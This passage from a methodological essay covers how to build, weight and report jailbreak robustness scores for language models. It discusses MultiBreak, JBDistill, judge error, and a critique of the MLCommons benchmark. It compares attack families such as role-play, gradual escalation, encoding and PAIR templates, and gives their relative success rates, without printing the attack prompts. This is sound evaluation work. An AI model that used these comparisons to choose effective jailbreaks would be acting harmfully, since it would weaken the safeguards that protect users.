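A team may also lose funding before it finishes collecting attacks. In *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, Kadane shows that a team can order its purchases so that, whenever collection stops, the dataset is as precise as possible for the money spent. It buys each next attack from the stratum where W_k²σ_k²/(c_k n_k(n_k + 1)) is largest. A team that instead buys all its single-turn attacks first and loses its funding halfway ends up with the usual skew toward them.

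### MultiBreak and automated conversations

The other way to fill a stratum whose attacks are hard to produce is to make them easier to produce. *MultiBreak* (May 2026) is the largest recent attempt to do this for conversations. It contains 10,389 multi-turn prompts on 2,665 distinct harmful goals, nearly twenty times as many prompts as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks.

The team pooled goals and conversations from 14 earlier datasets and removed near-duplicates. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, only 125 remained as distinct goals.

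Three small open models then wrote new conversations, which the team tested on four other open models with two automated judges. The team kept a conversation if it stayed close to its original goal and succeeded in at least three quarters of the model-judge pairs. When the results were mixed, another model rewrote the conversation, and the team kept the new version if it passed. The team then retrained the generators on the enlarged collection, including these rewrites, and removed goals that had already succeeded from the queue.

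For each goal, the generators had to write conversations of three lengths, drawn at random from two to six turns, so the final collection covers those lengths more evenly than the older datasets in the paper's comparison. However, its conversations have at most six turns, while the human conversations have up to 34.

*MultiBreak* reports that attack success rose by up to 44.8% when six-turn conversations replaced single messages. That was the largest gain among the five kinds of harm on which single messages did worst. Choosing kinds of harm for their low single-turn results makes a large gain more likely by chance. The conversations had also passed a test of whether they worked, and a different program wrote the single messages.

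A smaller test in the same paper avoids part of this problem by having the trained generators write conversations for 50 new goals without further training.

| Target | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains here are between about 3 and 13 percentage points. With 50 single messages per model, a rate of 8% means four successes, so even these gains are uncertain. Longer conversations did not consistently do better than shorter ones.

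The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, *MultiBreak* succeeded 83.3% of the time according to one judge and 26.6% according to the other. Its lead over the next-best dataset was 54 points with the first judge and 3 with the second. When people rated a sample, they agreed with the first judge far more often (77% against 13%), but that judge also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

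### Renewing a test set from a large pool

Attacks stop working as developers learn to block them, so a team may have to rebuild its dataset every few months. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes JBDistill, which mostly automates this. It runs existing attack methods against a few small "development" models, pools the resulting prompts, and selects a fixed set to use on every other model. To add a new attack method, a team runs it on the development models and repeats the selection.

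The researchers used 200 goals from HarmBench and four development models. They built separate test sets for single-turn and multi-turn attacks, each with 500 prompts from four attack methods. The table gives results on ten models that the researchers did not use to build the test sets. Separation is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Test set | How prompts were selected | Average success | Separation | Goals covered |
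|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Single-turn | Broke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Single-turn | Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Multi-turn | At random | 46.0% | 68.9% | 90.5% |
| Multi-turn | Best for each goal, then best overall | 78.1% | 80.0% | 100% |

Selecting the strongest single-turn prompts raised the average attack success rate by almost 29 points on the same models. It also made the test less useful for distinguishing the models, since prompts that break nearly all of them reveal few differences. But in the multi-turn set, one form of selection both raised the success rate and separated the models better. A team that wants to rank systems should therefore measure how well a test separates them, rather than assume that a harder test is better.

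Zhang and colleagues tested whether the development models bias the results. When they removed the Llama models and rebuilt the single-turn set, the success rate against a larger Llama model fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma changed the rates for two other Gemma models by at most 1.6 points. No model from either family moved more than one place in the ranking. When they rebuilt the set without any of its original prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order.

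The multi-turn set has an additional risk because it stores a development model's replies along with the attacker's messages. For one attack method, the researchers tested conversations made on each development model against the other three and found that they were not notably more effective on the model they were made on.

These tests are good at detecting bias toward particular models but much less useful for detecting bias toward particular attacks, because most of the rebuilt sets drew on the same few methods. If none of those methods produces a certain kind of conversation, every version of the dataset will lack it, and the rankings may still agree. JBDistill also has no agentic version, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it doesn't replace red teaming by people or by programs that adapt to each target.

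### Automation, experts and contests

Automated attacks are now much cheaper than human ones. *AMT-X* (2026) estimates that each automated multi-turn attack costs about 7 cents in model fees, more than two thirds of it for the target models' replies. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that a successful attack on an agent costs no more than 10 cents on average to generate. Prizes in the 2025 Gray Swan contest came to $2.77 per success, and experienced attackers needed about 15 minutes.

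The low prices exclude most of the cost of checking. If a person paid $20 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing an automated conversation, the review costs $3.33, about fifty times the model fees but still far below $25. At a total of $3.40 per conversation, the same $10,000 would buy about 232 single-turn, 440 multi-turn and 83 agentic attacks, and the standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 2.0. But if the automated conversations succeeded 25% of the time and experts would have succeeded 40% of the time, the score would be 5 points too low, which is ten times the reduction in standard error.

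Experts may not always be stronger. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), participants who used any automation solved 69.5% of the security challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those working by hand. Only 3–5% of users automated anything, so they may have been more skilled or have picked challenges that suited scripts. Nasr and colleagues warn that contest averages can make people look weak, because many entries come from beginners or from participants who submit the same thing repeatedly. They add that attempt counts are hard to compare across methods when a program makes orders of magnitude more attempts.

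Evidence on diversity is mixed too. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reached a 75% success rate with attacks designed by people, 78% with attacks proposed by its own program, and 82% with both (the paper's text says 86%). The higher rate for the combination suggests that the two sets of attacks exploit partly different weaknesses. *AutoRedClaw* covered all nine of its risk categories and all twelve strategies within its first 500 successful attacks, but that doesn't show how evenly the attacks were spread.

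Contests bring in many people with different ideas, and the prize rules influence what they submit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest with prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. The first two presumably encourage people to repeat whatever works, and the third to try something new. A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), produced 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants after duplicates were removed. Participants needed about 31 chats per success, close to the 29 attempts per success in the 2025 contest, so a team running a similar event can plan on roughly 30.

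Whatever its source, an attack is valid only if it achieves its goal. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agents in realistic applications, describes an agent that refused at first and later gave in, so judging only the first reply would have missed the attack's success. In another case, the attacker made progress but never obtained the secret, and treating a helpful tone as success would have wrongly counted the attack as successful. In the study's banking test, the attack counted only if the transaction went through. Experts and programs can both use such a check, and for agentic attacks it matters more than who wrote the text.

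### How automation can recreate the skew

A multi-turn stratum with ten thousand items may still consist of a few easily generated patterns, for example when the conversations are scripted. RedQueen, an older dataset that *MultiBreak* describes, combines 1,400 goals with 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations. If results for the same goal had a correlation of 0.5, these would provide about as much information as 2,700 independent conversations, and less after accounting for the correlation between conversations that share a template. *MultiBreak* has far more varied text, but its messages are also written in advance, so they do not change in response to a new target.

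To check for scripting, the team can run its generator against two systems that answer differently and compare the attacker's messages after the first reply. If the messages are the same, the attacker is following a script. For a stored dataset, the team can show labellers an attacker's message with two replies, one from the real conversation and one from another conversation on the same topic, and ask them to guess which reply came before the message. If they are right only half the time, the test has found no evidence that the attacker was reacting to the replies.

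A generator can also overuse a few techniques. *MultiBreak* sorts its attacks into seven families of technique, and two of them, gradual escalation and role-play, make up about 91% of the items. Its published diversity score of 0.94 out of 1 measures the spread across 26 kinds of harm. The same formula applied to the seven techniques gives 0.51. Using three generators didn't prevent this, perhaps because all three learned from the same starting conversations. The Italian students also relied heavily on a few techniques, so concentration alone doesn't prove that automation is the cause.

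Selecting attacks by success can also shift the topics. In *MultiBreak*, risky medical, legal, financial and technical advice grew from 8% of the original goals to 25% of the final items, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. The paper attributes such shifts to how hard the categories are to attack, so the final shares partly reflect where a few small models were weak.

To check whether a generator's habits skew the results, the team can remove each generator's items in turn, as Zhang and colleagues did with model families, and see whether the success rates or rankings change. This will miss habits that all the generators share, so the team should also pay people to attack a random sample of the same goals, with the same limit on attempts, and count the goals that only the people achieved. If there are many, the automated stratum is missing techniques that work, and those conversations show which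 ones to collect next.

For agents, the cheapest shortcut is to reuse environments. Suppose building an environment costs $900 and each attack inside it costs $10, so ten attacks in one environment average $100 each, the figure used above. The 66 agentic attacks would then come from about seven environments. A correlation of 0.1 between results within an environment would raise the standard error of the overall score from 2.5 points to 3.2, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 5.0.

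Besides counting the environments, the team can check for this by estimating the correlation r from the pilot and recomputing the score with each environment left out. The same estimate helps to plan the next purchase. With F and v again the costs of an environment and of each attack in it, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

m = √(F(1 − r) / (v r))

attacks per environment. At the prices above, that is about 28 attacks when r is 0.1 and nine or ten when r is 0.5. Adding a hundred attacks to each environment would make sense only if r were below about 0.01, meaning that results in the same inbox or shop were almost unrelated.

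## How to report a robustness score and check someone else's

Even a well-balanced dataset is easy to misread if its makers publish only the overall score. An attack success rate of 6% might mean that the system resists attacks well or that most of the attacks were weak. The people who ran the test usually have the numbers needed to tell which, so publishing them adds little work.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
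|---|---|
| The target: which system, with which settings, and which attacks the score should represent | A score for a bare model may not apply to a product with filters or tools |
| The dataset mix | Two scores can differ only because the mixes differ |
| The method of production | Ten thousand attacks from one template give far less information than ten thousand written separately |
| The success rate and item count in each stratum | Readers can recompute the score for their own mix and see which rates depend on a few items |
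| The number of attempts allowed for each goal | More attempts raise the success rate even if the system stays the same |
| The judge's errors in each stratum | A judge that misreads one type of reply makes one type of attack look stronger or weaker |
| The weights | An average may count attacks, goals or categories equally, and these give different results |
| The uncertainty | A gap between two systems may be chance |
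| The attacks left out | Readers may otherwise take an untested type of attack for one that the system resists |

### Attempts, unfinished runs and judge errors

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while the DeepInception template succeeded on 32% with only one. With at most five replies each, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

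Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a good example of clear labelling because it describes its scores for chemical and biological safeguards as the chance of a break "within one attempt". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on the chemical test. If each attempt independently had that chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one break about half the time. The headline figure covers both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so a reader also needs a separate rate for each.

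*GreyZone* points out that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that an agent resisted the attack. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks on an agent succeed, 50 fail and 30 time out. The success rate is 20% if the tester counts timeouts as failed attacks and 29% if the tester leaves them out, and it could have been as high as 50% if every run had finished. Agentic tests depend on more software than chat tests, so they presumably time out more often. Counting timeouts as failed attacks would then make agents look safer than they are compared with chatbots.

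Judges also make two kinds of error. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the expected score is

S = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show why a single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected scores are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

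Real judges can make much larger errors. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 replies. Gao's figures imply that for every 100 replies people considered harmful, a trained classifier flagged about 117, including false alarms. Of three general chat models acting as judges, the one that missed the most flagged only 6 or 7.

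Errors also vary by type of attack, so testers should report them for each stratum. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The paper also found that judges did little better than chance. But its human labellers saw only replies that one automated judge had flagged, so this finding does not apply to replies in general.

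### Applying the list to the MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first results of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which chooses its attacks using the Jailbreak 0.7 taxonomy. The researchers used a paired design. They sent 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open models. They then transformed the same seeds with twelve known attacks and sent the transformed prompts to the same models, with the same settings and judge. They scored only eleven of the attacks because the judge could not reliably handle the replies to the other one.

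A reply counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives usable help with it. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain seeds to 18.65% for the attacks. The difference of 7.57 percentage points, which MLCommons calls the resilience gap, is the more informative number. Without the rate for the plain seeds, a reader might attribute all the unsafe replies to the attacks, although many of the same requests would have produced one anyway. Both rates are percentages of replies rather than goals, so having eleven attacks per seed does not inflate the second.

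| Item | What MLCommons published |
|---|---|
| Target | Eight named open models and known single-turn attacks, with no target mix |
| Dataset mix | Seeds per hazard and categories of attack, but not the individual attacks |
| Method of production | How the team chose the seeds and attacks, but not the code or final prompts |
| Rates in each stratum | By hazard and by attack category, averaged over the models |
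| Attempts | One reply per prompt |
| Judge errors | Two overall rates, with no breakdown by stratum |
| Weights | Equal numbers of seeds per hazard, and roughly equal numbers of prompts per attack |
| Uncertainty | No margins of error |
| Attacks left out | A detailed list, including conversations, agents, images and extraction of system prompts |

Maple, Yucel and colleagues deserve credit for the last row. They clearly limit the benchmark to single-turn text attacks, so nobody who reads the scope should take 18.65% as a rate for conversations or agents. This matters because a single-turn rate is a poor guide to how a model handles conversations, as Conley and Chang found with commercial models.

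Failure rates also vary by attack category. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes of wording. A company that mostly faces copied role-play prompts should therefore expect a failure rate higher than the overall one. But it cannot work out the rate for the model it wants to buy, because MLCommons withholds each model's results by category. MLCommons plans to release these results once it can add margins of error. It also withholds the attack prompts, to avoid helping attackers or developers who would train on them.

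#### Checks a reader can make

The choice of models affects the average just as the choice of attacks does. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall gap was 7.57 points, so the other five must have averaged about −0.5, meaning that attacks made them slightly less likely to give an unsafe reply. Two models dropped out before the test finished. Adding two small models with the same average gap as the other three would have raised the overall figure to about 10 points.

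An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The gap later fell to 7.57 points, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn that this is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed.

The published judge errors are more puzzling. The judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so t is 83.6% and f is 37.9%. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

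α = (S − f) / (t − f) = (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −42%

A success rate cannot be negative, so these error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own replies. Even if every reply had been safe, a judge with this false-alarm rate would have flagged about 38% of them, twice the share it actually flagged. The error rates probably reflect the separate set of 859 replies that the researchers used to check the judge. That set came from 15 other seeds and 12 models, and it contained no replies to two of the attacks.

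So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the 18.65%. The measured gap could also be either too large or too small. If the judge were equally accurate with and without attacks, the measured gap would be t − f times the true one, which is too small. But attacks often produce stories or encoded text, which are harder to judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate were five points higher on those replies, this alone would add roughly four points to the gap.

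Readers can estimate a minimum margin of error. With 264 plain seeds and an unsafe rate of 11%, the 95% margin for one model is about 3.8 points. Pairing may reduce the margin for the gap, but the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could still easily be due to chance. The figures for individual hazards are less certain. For example, the 1.56% baseline for violent crime comes from three unsafe replies out of 192.

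#### Seeds that are easy to transform

MLCommons chose its seeds from about 12,000 public prompts. The team ran these on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. It then ranked them by how many models answered safely and kept the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers chose the final 24, favouring prompts that were short, direct and easy to transform with many attacks.

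The ease of generating attacks therefore influenced both the techniques and the goals in the dataset. It affected the goals because a long request full of context may lose its meaning when a program encodes or rearranges it. But real attackers also make long requests with plausible backstories.

The preference for short seeds probably widens the gap. Models tend to recognise short, blunt requests as harmful, which lowers the baseline, and the transformations work reliably on these requests. The effect on the 18.65% is harder to predict, because a long request with a convincing backstory might succeed more often than a short one, with or without an attack.

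We can't tell from the published results how large the effect is, because the team tested no longer seeds for comparison. Running the same attacks on 24 seeds drawn at random from the 75 finalists would measure the effect of the reviewers' choices. Drawing the seeds from the full 12,000 instead would also include the effect of the screening.

#### The most successful configurations

Many attacks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of examples in the prompt. For each attack, the MLCommons team tried various configurations on three models, using about 15 development seeds, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates.

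This makes the 18.65% higher than a typical configuration would give. It also widens the gap, because there is no configuration to choose for the plain seeds. The effect should be smaller than it was in development, since a configuration that happened to do well on 15 seeds may do less well on the 264 new ones. One development model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight the benchmark tested, and the researchers acknowledge that its gap may be too large for this reason.

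However, the score is probably too low for a determined attacker, who can try several configurations on the same goal and needs only one to work. The choice is reasonable for a stress test, but readers cannot tell how much it matters because the team does not publish success rates for the configurations it rejected.

### Union coverage and variant sensitivity

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures that would help here. Neither needs a target mix of attacks. Union coverage is the share of goals on which at least one tested configuration succeeds. Variant sensitivity compares the best configuration with the average one:

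variant sensitivity = (best − mean) / best

It is 0 if every configuration works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works.

A May 2026 study tested PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompt after each reply, on 100 goals from HarmBench. It used nine configurations: three templates, each with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Mistral 7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of goals and the average was 39.7%, so the variant sensitivity was 0.425. Union coverage, the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded, was 88%. A developer who fixed only the failures found by the best configuration would miss 19 goals on which another configuration succeeded.

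| Template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

Most of the variant sensitivity comes from the number of rounds rather than the template. With three rounds, the templates average 59%, and the variant sensitivity is only 0.145. The measure also depends on which weak configurations the testers include. Adding three useless ones to the nine would lower the mean to 29.8% and raise the variant sensitivity to 0.57 without making the attack any less dangerous. This is why Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to list every configuration they tried.

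Union coverage can't fall as testers add attempts, because a new attempt can add a goal but never remove one. The 88% took up to nine replies per goal, compared with three for the best configuration, so part of the increase may come from the extra attempts. With three replies per goal, spreading attempts across templates did worse, reaching 48% with one round of each template, compared with 69% for three rounds of the authority template. The researchers did not test the authority template with nine replies per goal, so the results can't show how many of the 19 additional goals needed a different template.

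False alarms build up over attempts, as they do over the replies in a conversation, so testers should publish a curve of union coverage against the number of attempts and have people check the successes.

With union coverage, unlike an average, a thousand copies of one template cannot outweigh a single successful conversation. But it includes only the attacks that someone tried. Testing nine versions of PAIR, or even 45, provides no information about planted instructions. A low figure may therefore mean only that the testers left out the type of attack that works. Testers should report union coverage for each stratum and leave the untested ones blank. The measure still depends on the mix of goals, since each goal has equal weight.

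MLCommons does not publish union coverage for v1.0. Across all pairs of a seed and a model, it must be at least 35.7%, the average success rate for role-play attacks. It could in principle be as high as 100%, because eleven attacks with the published average success rate of 18.65% could together cover every pair.

### When the aim is to find examples

All of this assumes the testers want to estimate how often attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often has a different purpose. It can serve as an "existence proof", showing that a failure is possible and revealing problems nobody had thought to test for. A team with this aim should try whatever attacks seem promising, and has no reason to balance them or give each one the same number of attempts.

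Such a team can claim that a particular version of a system failed in a particular way under stated conditions, and say how many times the failure recurred in repeated tries. It can also describe the harm and the effort the attack took. It should not calculate an attack success rate from its collection of successful attacks, because the collection leaves out the attempts that failed.

A skewed mix of attacks weakens a team's claim that a model has no failures, but not the evidence for failures the team found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The failures of Grok and Gemini would stand as findings even if the testers had used only one kind of attack, but the finding that the other two models' safeguards held depends on what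 the testers tried and how much they spent before stopping.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It notes that results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has tools. A team that finds nothing should publish these details, along with how many hours it spent or how many attempts it made.

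Kaur shows how much a failed search should change a reader's mind. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails nine times as often on acceptable systems as on unsafe ones. But if the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and few teams know their own. A team could estimate them by testing some systems with known weaknesses and some that have withstood earlier testing, without telling its members which are which.
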